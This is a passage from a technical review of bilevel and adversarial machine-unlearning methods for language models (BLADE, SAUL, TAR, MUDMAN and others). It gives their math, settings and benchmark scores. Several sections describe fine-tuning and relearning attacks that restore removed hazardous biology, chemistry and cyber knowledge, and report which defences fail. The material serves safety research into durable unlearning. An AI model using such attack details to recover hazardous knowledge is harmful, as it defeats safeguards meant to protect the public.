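With the soft version, forgetting can lose its priority altogether. In the BLUR example, where $\nabla f=(1,0)$ and $\nabla r=(-2,1)$, the experimental settings $\mu=1$ and $\gamma=0.2$ give a multiplier of 1.1, half of what the barrier requires. The direction is then $(-0.9,1)$, and the forget loss rises by $0.9\eta$. Under the method's theorem, a very large $\gamma$, proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ for a tolerance $\varepsilon$, prevents such failures, but the experiments keep $\gamma$ at 0.2.

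### The guarantee and its price

All three methods come with a proof that, in expectation, some point in a long enough run satisfies

$$\lVert\nabla f(\theta)\rVert^2\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\lVert\nabla r(\theta)+\lambda\nabla f(\theta)\rVert^2\le\varepsilon$$

up to a constant factor, for some $\lambda\ge0$. In words, the forget loss is nearly flat, and retention can hardly improve except in directions that would undo forgetting. Ahmadi and colleagues say that no earlier method had an explicit guarantee of both conditions when both losses are nonconvex and the gradients are noisy. BLUR's theorem assumes exact gradients. As with that theorem, a model that still recites the forget set with near certainty can meet the first condition.

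The price is the number of training examples processed:

| Method | Retain examples | Forget examples | Increase when $\varepsilon$ is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDBPG, best case | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | 16 and 64 times |
| PR-SDBPG | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ | 256 and 1,024 times |
| VR-PR-SDBPG | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | $\varepsilon^{-8}$ | 64 and 256 times |

SDBPG's better rate assumes that, in a run of $K$ steps, the expected number of visits to the "bad region" grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$. Ahmadi and colleagues use this term for the region where the forget gradient is small and conflicts with the retain gradient. When the method detects this region, it sets $\lambda$ to zero and follows only the retain gradient. Ahmadi and colleagues expect these steps to raise the forget loss and so move the model out of the region.

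This assumption is awkward for unlearning. If retention still conflicts with forgetting at the solution, then near the solution the forget gradient is small and the two objectives' gradients oppose each other, so these points belong to the bad region. The method would have to reach the solution while rarely entering the region around it, and it would stop protecting forgetting whenever it did. PR-SDBPG and its variance-reduced form don't need the assumption, which is the main reason to use them despite the extra computation.

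### Runs on TOFU and MUSE News

Ahmadi and colleagues ran their methods with NPO as the forget loss and the ordinary loss on the retain data. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains only a small set of added weights. For comparison, they ran the plain barrier method with large fixed batches.

| | TOFU, 5% task | MUSE News |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 2 7B |
| Data | 200 forget and 3,800 retain questions | 100 forget and 100 retain questions |
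| Stochastic methods | 1,500 steps of 8 examples | 1,500 steps of 4 examples |
| Large-batch method | 60 steps of 600 examples | 80 steps of 200 examples |

The paper plots the average squared sizes of the forget gradient and the update direction, each relative to its starting value. Both fell faster per example processed with the stochastic methods. SDBPG was the fastest, followed by the variance-reduced version and then PR-SDBPG. The large-batch method needed fewer steps but many more examples. All the methods used the same step size, which favours the stochastic ones because the large-batch method's less noisy gradient would usually allow larger steps.

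These runs test sample efficiency, but their batches are far too small for SDBPG's theorem to apply. For 1,500 steps, the theorem requires 1,500 retain examples and 2.25 million forget examples in every batch. The experiments used four of each on TOFU and two of each on News.

Ahmadi and colleagues report no forget quality, model utility or memory scores, so the runs don't show whether any model forgot anything. The models may have had little to forget, because the researchers name Meta's released models as their starting points and describe no earlier fine-tuning on the test data. Without such fine-tuning, neither model would have learned the material it was supposed to forget, since TOFU describes fictitious authors and the News articles appeared after August 2023, when Llama 2 was already public.

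## The case for forgetting on the outer level and repairing utility on the inner: the BLADE method

BLUR and OFMU both treat forgetting as the lower-level problem and optimise retention subject to its solution. In August 2026, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues proposed the opposite arrangement. Their method, BLADE (Bilevel Low-rank Augmented-Lagrangian Erasure), trains on the retain set in the inner loop, then takes one forgetting step in the outer loop under a retain budget. They chose this order for reasons of optimisation, not legal priority. They expect a model to keep more of its utility if retain training repairs the small loss from each forgetting step before the next one.

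### Why repair comes first

A neural network uses the same weights and internal features for many pieces of knowledge, so a step that disturbs the forget set also disturbs related material in the retain set. An inner loop takes several steps for every outer step. If forgetting were in the inner loop, the model would take several damaging steps with no repair between them, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues doubt that one outer step could reliably undo the damage. They therefore put repair in the inner loop and forgetting in the outer one, and want each forgetting step to be small enough for the next inner loop to fix.

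The BLADE paper supports its claim about shared features by citing *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which measured how unlearning affects accuracy on related and unrelated data. In one experiment, an existing method called DELETE was used to remove aquarium fish from an image classifier that sorted pictures into 20 broad classes, such as fish. Training accuracy on aquarium fish fell from almost 100% to zero. Accuracy on other fish fell from 100% to 4%, while accuracy on everything else fell only to 98%. In a classifier of toxic text, another method cut accuracy by 37 points on harmless sentences about the group of people in the forget set, and by 7 points on other sentences.

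Neither classifier generates text, so this is indirect evidence about LLMs. But it fits what Li and colleagues saw in Zephyr-7B, which lost knowledge of harmless virology along with hazardous biology.

The same experiments also show that repair can undo some of the forgetting. When Cheng and colleagues retrained their classifier on the other fish, they used a projection that held the average loss on aquarium fish steady, but accuracy on aquarium fish still rose from zero to 19%. The repair had lowered the loss on the aquarium fish that most resembled other fish and raised it on the rest, which kept the average constant. BLADE's inner loop has no protection against this kind of relearning, so the outer step has to detect and reverse it.

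The argument about step counts applies better to OFMU, which takes about five forgetting steps in a row, than to BLUR, which has no inner loop. A developer could also make the inner forgetting steps smaller, or use a forget loss that switches off. BLADE uses such a loss, but it still scored much worse in a single run with the loops swapped.

### One round of training

BLADE leaves the original weights frozen and trains LoRA adapters, the small sets of added weights that Ahmadi and colleagues also used. Each original weight matrix $W_0$ becomes

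$$W = W_0 + s\,BA,$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale and only $A$ and $B$ change. $B$ has just 16 columns and $A$ just 16 rows (8 in the smallest model), so their product can alter the matrix only in a limited number of directions. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues hope that this limit prevents drastic changes. They put the trainable share of a 7B model at about 0.2%, but with adapters on all seven matrices in every layer of Llama 2 7B it comes to 40 million weights, or 0.6%.

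Switching off the adapters restores the original model. This is convenient if an unlearning run goes wrong, but it also means the forgotten data is still in the frozen weights. A developer with a duty to delete that data would have to merge the adapters into the model and destroy the old copy.

Before training, BLADE measures the average retain loss over three batches and sets the retain budget $\varepsilon$ to a fixed multiple of it. Each round then goes as follows:

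1. *Repair.* Take $K=3$ steps of plain gradient descent on the retain loss, with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$.
2. *Check the budget.* Measure the retain loss on a fresh batch and subtract $\varepsilon$. Call the result $v$, which is positive if the model is over budget.
3. *Forget.* Take one step with the Adam optimiser on the forget loss plus terms that penalise $v$. The learning rate is $5\times10^{-5}$ on TOFU and $3\times10^{-5}$ elsewhere.
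4. *Update the multiplier* that sets how heavily the next outer step will weigh retention.

If the retain loss exceeds twice the budget after an outer step, BLADE adds up to nine more repair steps. A tenth of the way through training, it rescales the outer learning rate once, by a factor between 0.3 and 3, so that forgetting stays on schedule. Training stops when the forget loss has almost stopped changing, or after a maximum of 150 to 500 rounds, depending on the test.

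Toufikuzzaman and colleagues say the inner loop can keep up with the damage because its learning rate is higher. But the inner loop uses plain gradient descent and the outer loop uses Adam, so their learning rates aren't comparable. A plain step is the learning rate times the gradient, and the listed settings clip gradients to a length of 1. If that clipping applies to the inner loop, three repair steps move the model by at most 0.0006. Adam rescales the gradient so that every weight can move by about the learning rate. With 40 million weights, one outer step can move the model by $3\times10^{-5}\times\sqrt{4\times10^7}\approx0.19$, about 300 times as far as the three repair steps.

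To first order, three repair steps with a gradient of length 1 lower the retain loss by only 0.0006. The inner loop can therefore do little of the repair it is meant to do, and most of the protection must come from the retention terms in the outer step. This is consistent with a run on MUSE Books that used no inner steps and scored nearly as well as the full method.

### A forget loss that stops

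BLADE's forget loss rewards uncertainty. At each position $t$ in the forget text, the model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a probability $p_t(v)$ of coming next. The entropy

$$H_t=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

is zero if the model is certain of the next token and $\log V$ if it spreads its probability evenly over all $V$ tokens. Training for maximum entropy is an old idea, but it keeps pushing until the distribution is perfectly even. BLADE's *clamped* entropy stops earlier:

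$$f=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\bigl(0,\;\tau\log V-H_t\bigr),\qquad \tau=0.7.$$

Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the maximum entropy is 10.37 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) and the threshold is 7.26 nats. A model at that threshold is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 1,420 tokens. Any position at or above the threshold contributes nothing to the loss or its gradient. A model can therefore reach the minimum of this loss, whereas it can only approach the minimum of NPO or SimNPO.

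Because the clamp works token by token, it also guards against the problem Cheng and colleagues found. Extra uncertainty about one token doesn't count towards forgetting, so it can't offset another token that the model relearned during the repair.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also prove that the gradient of this loss is bounded, and they contrast it with gradient ascent. The proof assumes that $B_z$ bounds the size of the logits and $G$ bounds how fast they change with the weights. The bound for clamped entropy is $(2B_z+\log V)\,G$ per token. Under the same assumptions, the gradient for gradient ascent is at most $\sqrt2\,G$, which is smaller. Bounded gradients therefore can't explain why BLADE is more stable, but the fact that the clamped loss's gradient drops to zero could.

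The threshold applies only to the model's uncertainty, so a model can meet it and still rank the correct token first. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 36% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 31,999, the entropy is about 7.3 nats and the loss is zero. But the correct token is still by far the most likely, so a chatbot that always picks the most likely token would produce it. The margin loss of Entesari and colleagues rules this out because it limits the top probability directly. BLADE's low scores for word overlap on TOFU suggest that this case is rare there, but BLADE's loss doesn't prevent it.

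### The retain budget

The budget multiple is 0.85 on TOFU and 3.2 on MUSE and KnowUnDo, and these numbers ask for very different things.

A multiple of 0.85 sets the budget 15% below the initial retain loss, so the original model already exceeds it. BLADE therefore has to fit the retain set better than the original model did while it forgets. Entesari and colleagues had advised against this because it risks overfitting to the retain set.

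With a multiple of 3.2, the retain loss may more than triple. If the model at first gives the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 50%, this can fall to $0.5^{3.2}$, or 11%, within the budget, which would make the model much worse. BLADE doesn't seem to use the whole budget, since its score for retained knowledge on MUSE Books is 0.64, against 0.67 for the original model in the tests of Reisizadeh and colleagues.

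Toufikuzzaman and colleagues say that defining the budget as a multiple removes the need to calibrate it by hand for each benchmark. But the multiple, which sets how much damage to retention is acceptable, is one of the few settings they changed between benchmarks.

### A ratchet that slips

The outer step minimises an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian that PDU uses:

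$$f(\theta)+\lambda v+\frac{\rho}{2}\max(0,v)^2,\qquad v=r(\theta)-\varepsilon.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 1, and $\rho=0.1$. The quadratic term acts only when the model is over budget, and its effect is small. With $v=0.5$, it raises the weight on the retain gradient from 1 to 1.05. The linear term always acts, so the model is penalized even for a retain loss within budget, contrary to the paper's claim that it is "never penalized". At the start of training, the outer step is an equally weighted sum.

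After each outer step, the multiplier changes by different amounts in the two directions:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\begin{cases}\lambda+\rho\,|v| & \text{if } v>0,\\ \lambda-\alpha\rho\,|v| & \text{if } v\le0,\end{cases}\qquad\alpha=0.1.$$

A violation of 0.5 raises the multiplier $\lambda$ by $0.1\times0.5=0.05$. A step that is within budget by the same amount lowers it by 0.005, so ten such steps undo the increase. $\lambda$ therefore decays slowly after a violation, and it does fall in Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' runs on KnowUnDo's privacy data, although they call the rule a ratchet that permanently strengthens protection after any violation.

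The slow decay still builds in a useful safety margin. Suppose one batch in eleven is over budget by 0.5 and the other ten are under it by 0.5. The one increase cancels the ten decreases, so $\lambda$ stays the same even though the average retain loss is 0.41 below the budget. PDU's symmetric rule would lower $\lambda$ here and use more of the budget for forgetting.

BLADE's published rule also lacks PDU's lower limit of zero on $\lambda$. On MUSE, a starting retain loss of 1 gives a budget of 3.2. A model that stays near its starting loss is then 2.2 under budget, which lowers $\lambda$ by 0.022 per round and takes it to zero in 46 rounds. Below zero, the outer step would reward a *higher* retain loss. The paper's theory assumes $\lambda$ is positive, and the code may enforce this.

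Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, use the standard rule, with the floor at zero, but they turn the constraint round. They minimise the retain loss subject to $L_f(\theta)\ge a$, where $L_f$ is the ordinary loss on the forget set and $a$ is the level that counts as forgotten. Their multiplier follows

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\mu\,(a-L_f(\theta))\bigr),$$

with a positive constant $\mu$. While the model still remembers too much, the pressure to forget grows. Once it has forgotten enough for long enough, $\lambda$ reaches zero and training continues on the retain loss alone.

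This gives forgetting priority up to a stated level, without an inner loop and without requiring the lowest possible forget loss. Choi and colleagues report that adding this rule to several existing methods improved their utility on TOFU. SAUL and BLADE both set a threshold at which forgetting is enough. SAUL applies it to the average loss, so a few badly damaged answers could meet the threshold while the model still remembers others. BLADE applies it to every token.

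### The problem as written and the problem as solved

Formally, BLADE minimises the forget loss over models that minimise the retain loss, subject to the retain budget. Read literally, this gives retention absolute priority. It also means the budget cannot affect which of these models is chosen, because they all have the same retain loss, so either all of them meet the budget or none does.

Whether this leaves any room to forget depends on how many such models there are. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) studies networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly in many different ways. The original model may already fit the retain set perfectly, in which case the retain loss has no gradient to follow and minimising it doesn't by itself remove anything. Unlearning then needs a rule for choosing among the models that fit. Block and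 colleagues choose the simplest, while BLADE's literal formulation chooses the one most uncertain about the forget set, which needn't resemble a retrained model.

The algorithm solves a different problem, because three short steps do not get close to a minimum of the retain loss. BLADE alternates between two objectives under a constraint. To show the effect, we return to the earlier example of alternating steps, with a retain loss of $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and a forget loss of $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, and add a budget of 0.125 and a multiplier that follows BLADE's rule and settings. All steps again have size 0.1.

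| Problem or algorithm | Where $\theta$ ends |
|---|---|
| Bilevel problem, read literally | 0 |
| Retain budget alone, no nesting | 0.50 |
| BLADE after 250 rounds | 0.18 after repair, 0.25 after forgetting |
| BLADE run to the end, $\lambda$ stops at zero | 0.21 after repair, 0.29 after forgetting |
| BLADE run to the end, $\lambda$ may go negative | 0.50 after repair, 0.69 after forgetting |

If $\lambda$ is not allowed below zero, the repair steps keep the model well inside the budget, so it forgets less than the budget permits. Without that floor, $\lambda$ falls to −2.7, where the outer step cancels the repair and the model ends each inner loop exactly on the budget. After 250 rounds $\lambda$ is still about 0.73, so a run of that length stops before either outcome.

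None of the BLADE rows gives the literal solution. Which goal has priority depends mainly on the budget. The loops are in the same order on TOFU and MUSE, but the tight budget on TOFU favours retention, while the loose budget on MUSE leaves much more room for forgetting.

### Results on TOFU, MUSE and KnowUnDo

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues repeated their main experiments with five random seeds, so their averages are more reliable than BLUR's results, which come from single runs. The table below gives their combined score for utility and forgetting on TOFU (higher is better). The columns give the model size and the share of authors to forget.

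| Method | 1B, 1% | 1B, 5% | 1B, 10% | 3B, 1% | 3B, 5% | 3B, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| RMU | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| BLUR–NPO | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| PDU | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| BLADE | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

BLADE is the most consistent method, and on the 1B model it has the highest score in every column, though only narrowly in the last. Its lead over PDU shrinks as the forget set grows. When the forget set contains 1% of the authors, BLADE is more than 0.10 ahead on both models. At 10%, the two are almost level on the 1B model and PDU is ahead on the 3B model. Most of the 6% average improvement the paper reports therefore comes from the smallest task, which has only 40 questions to forget. These scores keep rising as a model forgets more, and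 BLADE's are higher than those of the retrained models.

BLUR performs much worse in this rerun than Reisizadeh and colleagues reported. On the 10% task with the 1B model, they measured a utility of 0.55, while in the rerun it averages 0.09 and varies widely between seeds. The rerun may have used settings that don't suit BLUR, so the table is weak evidence of which order of levels is better.

On MUSE, both models are Llama 2 7B. The table gives the combined score for Books and News, and the three parts of that score for News only.

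| Method | Books, combined | News, knowledge of forget set (lower is better) | News, verbatim memory (lower is better) | News, retained knowledge | News, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| SimNPO | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| RMU | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| BLUR–NPO | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| PDU | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
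| BLADE | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

BLADE does best on Books, where it removes all measurable verbatim memory of the novels and most of the knowledge in them, and retains more from the fan encyclopedia than any other method. In the paper's example, only the BLADE model still answers "Luna Lovegood" when asked whom Ginny recommended to accompany Harry in Cho's place. When asked to name the man arrested for the Riddle murders, which it should have forgotten, it answers "197". On TOFU, it can respond to questions about forgotten material with strings of meaningless tokens. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues prefer this to a plausible falsehood, but if the data is private, an observer might also be able to infer from such answers what the developer tried to remove.

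On News, PDU beats BLADE on all three measures. BLADE lowers the score for knowledge of the forget set by only about a seventh from the 0.64 that Reisizadeh and colleagues measured for the original model. PDU's result depends on its settings. Its retained-knowledge score is 0.51 in this comparison, but Entesari and colleagues got 0.40 with the same model.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suggest that News is harder because its forget and retain sets are so alike, since both come from the same pool of BBC articles. The cosine similarity of the two sets' weighted word counts is 0.96, against 0.39 for Books and at most 0.52 for the other datasets. They present this explanation as an assumption, and word counts don't measure shared features inside a model. Overlap also can't explain why PDU does better on the same data. PDU has a retain budget but no inner loop, so if overlap is the reason to repair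 first, BLADE should have its clearest advantage over it on News.

BLADE has the highest combined score for forgetting, retention and MMLU accuracy on both parts of KnowUnDo. It scores 0.477 on copyright, compared with 0.461 for SimNPO, and 0.605 on privacy, compared with 0.546 for PDU.

The copyright result means little, because the model scores 0.456 before any unlearning and perfect forgetting with no damage would raise this only to 0.480. Privacy is a better test. The original model's answers overlap 66.5% with the private details, and BLADE cuts this overlap by 81% while keeping 87% of the original retain score.

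An LLM judge, mostly Claude Opus 4.7, also checked the answers for paraphrases that word overlap would miss. It scored BLADE highest on TOFU, Books and KnowUnDo, but PDU again scored higher on News.

### Larger forget sets and repeated requests

The strongest case for BLADE comes from its stress tests on News. MUSE had extended the News forget set to 3.3 million tokens and split it into four parts for successive deletion requests. The methods it tested lost utility when the forget set grew and when requests came one after another. Entesari and colleagues left repeated requests to future work.

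Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran both tests with BLADE and PDU. BLADE's combined score stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 when the forget set was four times as large and through four successive deletion requests. PDU's score fell to 0.005 on the larger set, and in the successive-request test it fell from 0.58 to 0.02 after the second request. A provider that expects a steady flow of deletion requests would have good reason to prefer BLADE to PDU as configured here.

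BLADE's stability is less impressive when we compare it with no unlearning at all. The same formula gives 0.43 for the original model, using the scores that Reisizadeh and colleagues measured. BLADE stays about 0.1 above that throughout because it forgets little of what the articles say, and a method that changes the model only slightly is also less likely to break it.

The tests don't show which part of BLADE prevents the collapse. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues credit the bounded loss, the adapters and the multiplier together. PDU trained all the weights, so using adapters alone might have prevented its collapse. The amount of training may also have differed. In the main experiments, PDU made ten passes through the data, while BLADE stopped after at most 300 rounds on News. If the same settings applied here, quadrupling the forget set would have roughly quadrupled PDU's training steps but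 added none to BLADE's.

A different experiment suggests that handling repeated requests doesn't require nesting. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) reports results on the four-request test for a new method and for ordinary NPO with a retention term. Both preserved utility well when the retention data came from a larger set of pretraining text. The experimenters chose the number of steps, since MUSE doesn't specify when to stop after each request. More retain data may therefore protect a model as well as a second loop does, but nobody has compared the two directly.

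### Whole fields of knowledge

BLADE's tests all concern particular people, books or articles. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues did not try to remove a whole domain, such as all unsafe biology, and they warn that such a domain may overlap too much with harmless knowledge for BLADE to separate the two. The method has no results on WMDP, where BLUR with the RMU losses did well.

The results on News make this warning more serious. Hazardous and harmless biology share vocabulary, facts and methods, and a retain set of general text would do little to help the inner loop repair the harmless part. A retain set of biology papers would cover it, but Li and colleagues found that training on such text tends to restore the hazardous knowledge. BLADE would train on those papers before every forgetting step.

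Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also acknowledge that BLADE loses much of its forgetting when an attacker fine-tunes the model. They think this happens because the outer step stops as soon as the model passes the threshold. They suggest training against an adversary in the outer loop so that forgetting ends with a margin of safety.

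## The case for training against a simulated relearner

BLUR, OFMU and BLADE all nest forgetting and retention, one inside the other, but none of them prepares the model to resist someone trying to restore the knowledge. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and fine-tune them. Some researchers therefore use the inner problem to simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model to restore what it forgot. The outer problem is to find weights for which the attack fails and the model is still useful. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed a version for LLMs in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, building on a 2023 proposal for smaller language models. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suggest a similar addition to BLADE.

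### An attacker on the inner level

Let $a(\phi)$ be the ordinary training loss on the attacker's data, which is low when a model with weights $\phi$ knows the material. The developer releases weights $\theta$, and the attacker starts from them and takes $K$ training steps:

$$\min_\theta\; f(\phi_K(\theta))+\lambda\,r(\theta),\qquad \phi_0=\theta,\quad \phi_{k+1}=\phi_k-\alpha\nabla a(\phi_k).$$

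The forget loss applies to the model after the attack, and the retain loss to the model before it.

This is a general bilevel problem with two sets of weights. In the simple form, both levels optimise the same weights and the lower level has priority. Here, the developer controls only $\theta$ and has to anticipate how the attacker's result depends on it. The attacker's goal has no priority and is included only because the developer expects someone to pursue it.

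The limit on $K$ is essential because an attacker with unlimited time and data could train a model from scratch, and the choice of $\theta$ would make no difference. Stopping the inner loop early is part of the problem definition here, whereas in BLADE it is an approximation. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who uses far less computation than the original training took.

### The first-order approximation

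To improve $\theta$, the developer needs to know how a small change in it would alter the attacked model. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta f(\phi_K(\theta))=J^\top\nabla f(\phi_K),\qquad J=\bigl(I-\alpha\nabla^2a(\phi_{K-1})\bigr)\cdots\bigl(I-\alpha\nabla^2a(\phi_0)\bigr).$$

Each of the attacker's steps contributes a matrix of second derivatives. A program can avoid forming these matrices, but it still has to work backwards through the whole attack, which takes a lot of compute and memory for an LLM. The first-order approximation replaces $J$ with the identity matrix. The developer runs the attack on a copy of the model, calculates the gradient of the forget loss at the attacked weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This treats the attack as adding the same change to $\theta$ whatever its value.

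A model with two weights shows what the approximation keeps and loses. Let the attacker's loss be $\tfrac12(100\phi_1^2+\phi_2^2)$, and suppose the developer wants it to be high after the attack. Both weights start at 1, and the attacker takes 64 steps of size 0.001. This brings the steep weight, $\phi_1$, down to 0.001, but the flat weight, $\phi_2$, only to 0.94. The developer could push the weights in proportion to any of these gradients:

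| Gradient of the attacker's loss | Steep weight | Flat weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack (gradient ascent) | 100 | 1 |
| After the attack, first-order | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| After the attack, exact | 0.00014 | 0.88 |

Gradient ascent changes almost only the steep weight, where the attacker repairs the damage almost at once. The first-order method changes the flat weight, where damage lasts, eight times as much as the steep one. With the exact gradient, that ratio is about 6,300. The first-order method therefore captures much of the benefit of simulating an attack, but it overestimates how long some of the damage will last.

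*Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that second derivatives bring no improvement in ordinary meta-learning, which looks for weights that fine-tuning can improve quickly. The finding may not carry over to unlearning, which has the opposite aim of making removed knowledge hard to relearn.

### TAR: simulating a full fine-tuning attack

Tamirisa and colleagues call their method Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It begins with an ordinary unlearning method, Random Mapping, which pushes the model's activations on forget text towards fixed random vectors, much as RMU does. Then it repeats the following 750 times:

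1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as one of several simulated attackers would.
2. At regular points along the way, calculate a forget loss on text that this attacker did not use, and average the gradients.
3. Update the original weights with this average and a retention gradient.

Measuring the loss at several points during one simulated attack covers attacks of different lengths. The six simulated attackers for biology combine three choices of fine-tuning data with two learning rates. The data is either one of two collections of biology text, or retain data followed by biology text.

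TAR's outer problem is still a weighted sum, which for biology gives the forget loss a weight of 4 and the retain loss a weight of 1. The retain loss combines the ordinary loss with the squared distance between the new and old activations. The nesting therefore simulates the attacker, while the priority between forgetting and retention still depends on the weights.

The choice of forget loss mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to raise the attacker's own loss, the model learned to make that loss explode in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. Maximising entropy worked better. By the end of training, entropy stayed high throughout the 64 simulated steps.

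They tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with 26 fine-tuning attacks for biology and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, most of them 500 steps long. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the WMDP questions before the attacks and the average accuracy after them. The MMLU scores leave out the subjects closest to each hazard.

| Domain | No defence | RMU, before → after | TAR, before → after | MMLU, no defence → TAR |
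|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

On these averages, RMU offers little protection and TAR a great deal, at a cost of about 11 points on MMLU. Tamirisa and colleagues also removed parts of the method in the biology test:

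| Version | MMLU | Biology before | Biology after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Mapping only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Adversarial training only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both, forget weight 1 | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 |
| Both, forget weight 4 | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The resistance clearly comes from the adversarial training. The lower forget weight looks like a better trade-off, since it reduces resistance by less than five points and preserves almost eight more points on MMLU.

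The version without Random Mapping answers 47% of the hazardous questions correctly before the attacks, so it still has much of the knowledge. After fine-tuning on hazardous material, it answers only 35.5% correctly. Adversarial training can therefore make an attack damage the model without first removing the hazardous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues report similar damage with the full TAR method. When accuracy on hazardous questions stays low after an attack, the attacked model also does badly on harmless ones.

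They regard that as the attacker's problem but point out that it could also affect an innocent user whose data happens to include forget-set material. Fine-tuning on unrelated data did work. Training the biology model on economics texts raised its economics score by five points and its hazardous biology score by only two.

Resistance also depends on which attackers the developer simulates. Earlier versions of TAR failed against attacks that mixed retain data with hazardous text. Simulating this kind of attack during training cut accuracy after the attack from 58.7% to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, but the result also shows how much less resistant a model can be to attacks the developer didn't simulate.

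### MUDMAN: one loop and a mask

Sondej and colleagues keep the simulated attacker but remove the inner loop. Their method, MUDMAN, makes a copy of the model from time to time and trains it on the forget set alongside the original. Each round consists of one step of each kind:

1. Train the original model on retain data, using a running average of its recent retain gradients.
2. Train the copy on forget data, as an attacker would.
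3. Calculate the forget gradient on the copy and scale it to length 1.
4. Set this gradient to zero for every weight where its sign differs from the sign of the averaged retain gradient.
5. Apply what remains to the original model.

Sondej and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why the copy might help, but don't test it directly. Ordinary unlearning may only switch off the parts of the network that hold the knowledge, and training can't find and change inactive parts. Fine-tuning the copy switches them on again, so that training can continue to erase them.

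The fourth step, disruption masking, is the paper's main contribution. Suppose the forget gradient is $(3,-4)$ and the retain gradient is $(1,2)$. A small step of size $\eta$ along the full forget gradient would lower the forget loss by $25\eta$ and raise the retain loss by $5\eta$. The mask leaves $(3,0)$, and a step along this lowers the forget loss by $9\eta$ and the retain loss by $3\eta$. With exact gradients at the same weights, a masked step can't raise either loss to first order. But MUDMAN takes the forget gradient from the copy, so the guarantee for forgetting doesn't strictly carry over to the original model.

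Sondej and colleagues tested unlearning of Python programming and hazardous biology on models with 14 million, 135 million and 1 billion weights. For each method they ran hundreds of trials with different settings, and each trial ended with the same amount of relearning. They rejected any trial in which the retain loss rose by more than 0.05 or, in the biology test, MMLU accuracy fell by more than one point. TAR's published results show far more damage than these limits allow.

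Under these conditions, they report that MUDMAN does 40% better than TAR. They adapted their TAR baseline to use a single loop and omit Random Mapping, TAR's first stage. The omission may matter less than it seems, because removing that stage hardly changed accuracy after attacks in Tamirisa and colleagues' own test. The single loop is a larger change, since it replaces TAR's sampling of many points along a complete attack.

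The mask accounts for most of the improvement. Scaling the forget gradient also helps. In one test on the smallest model, the loss on the forget set after relearning was 8.5 with scaling and 4.8 without it. The simulated attacker improves results in most tests, but it made no difference when Sondej and colleagues tried to unlearn a tendency towards cruelty. These results support the adversarial approach, but they give at least as much support to avoiding updates that harm retention, a method from single-objective unlearning.

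Some of their failed experiments are also useful. Training several attackers was no better than training one for longer with the same computation. Finding the relevant weights once, before unlearning, worked about as well as a simulated attacker at first, but that information soon went out of date.

The main weakness is that the settings were chosen to do well after the same kind of relearning used in the final test. Sondej and colleagues used only fine-tuning to bring the knowledge back, and they recommend trying other methods.

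### Sharpness-aware unlearning: a worst-case change of weights

A much cheaper adversary skips the training run and makes one small change to the weights. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write the problem as

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\;f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,r(\theta).$$

The adversary looks for the change $\delta$, of length at most $\rho$, that undoes the most forgetting. Its objective is exactly the reverse of the developer's forget loss. In TAR, the adversary and the developer use different losses, since the adversary tries to predict the text and the developer tries to keep the model's predictions uncertain.

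For a small $\rho$ the best change lies along the gradient:

$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla f(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla f(\theta)\rVert}.$$

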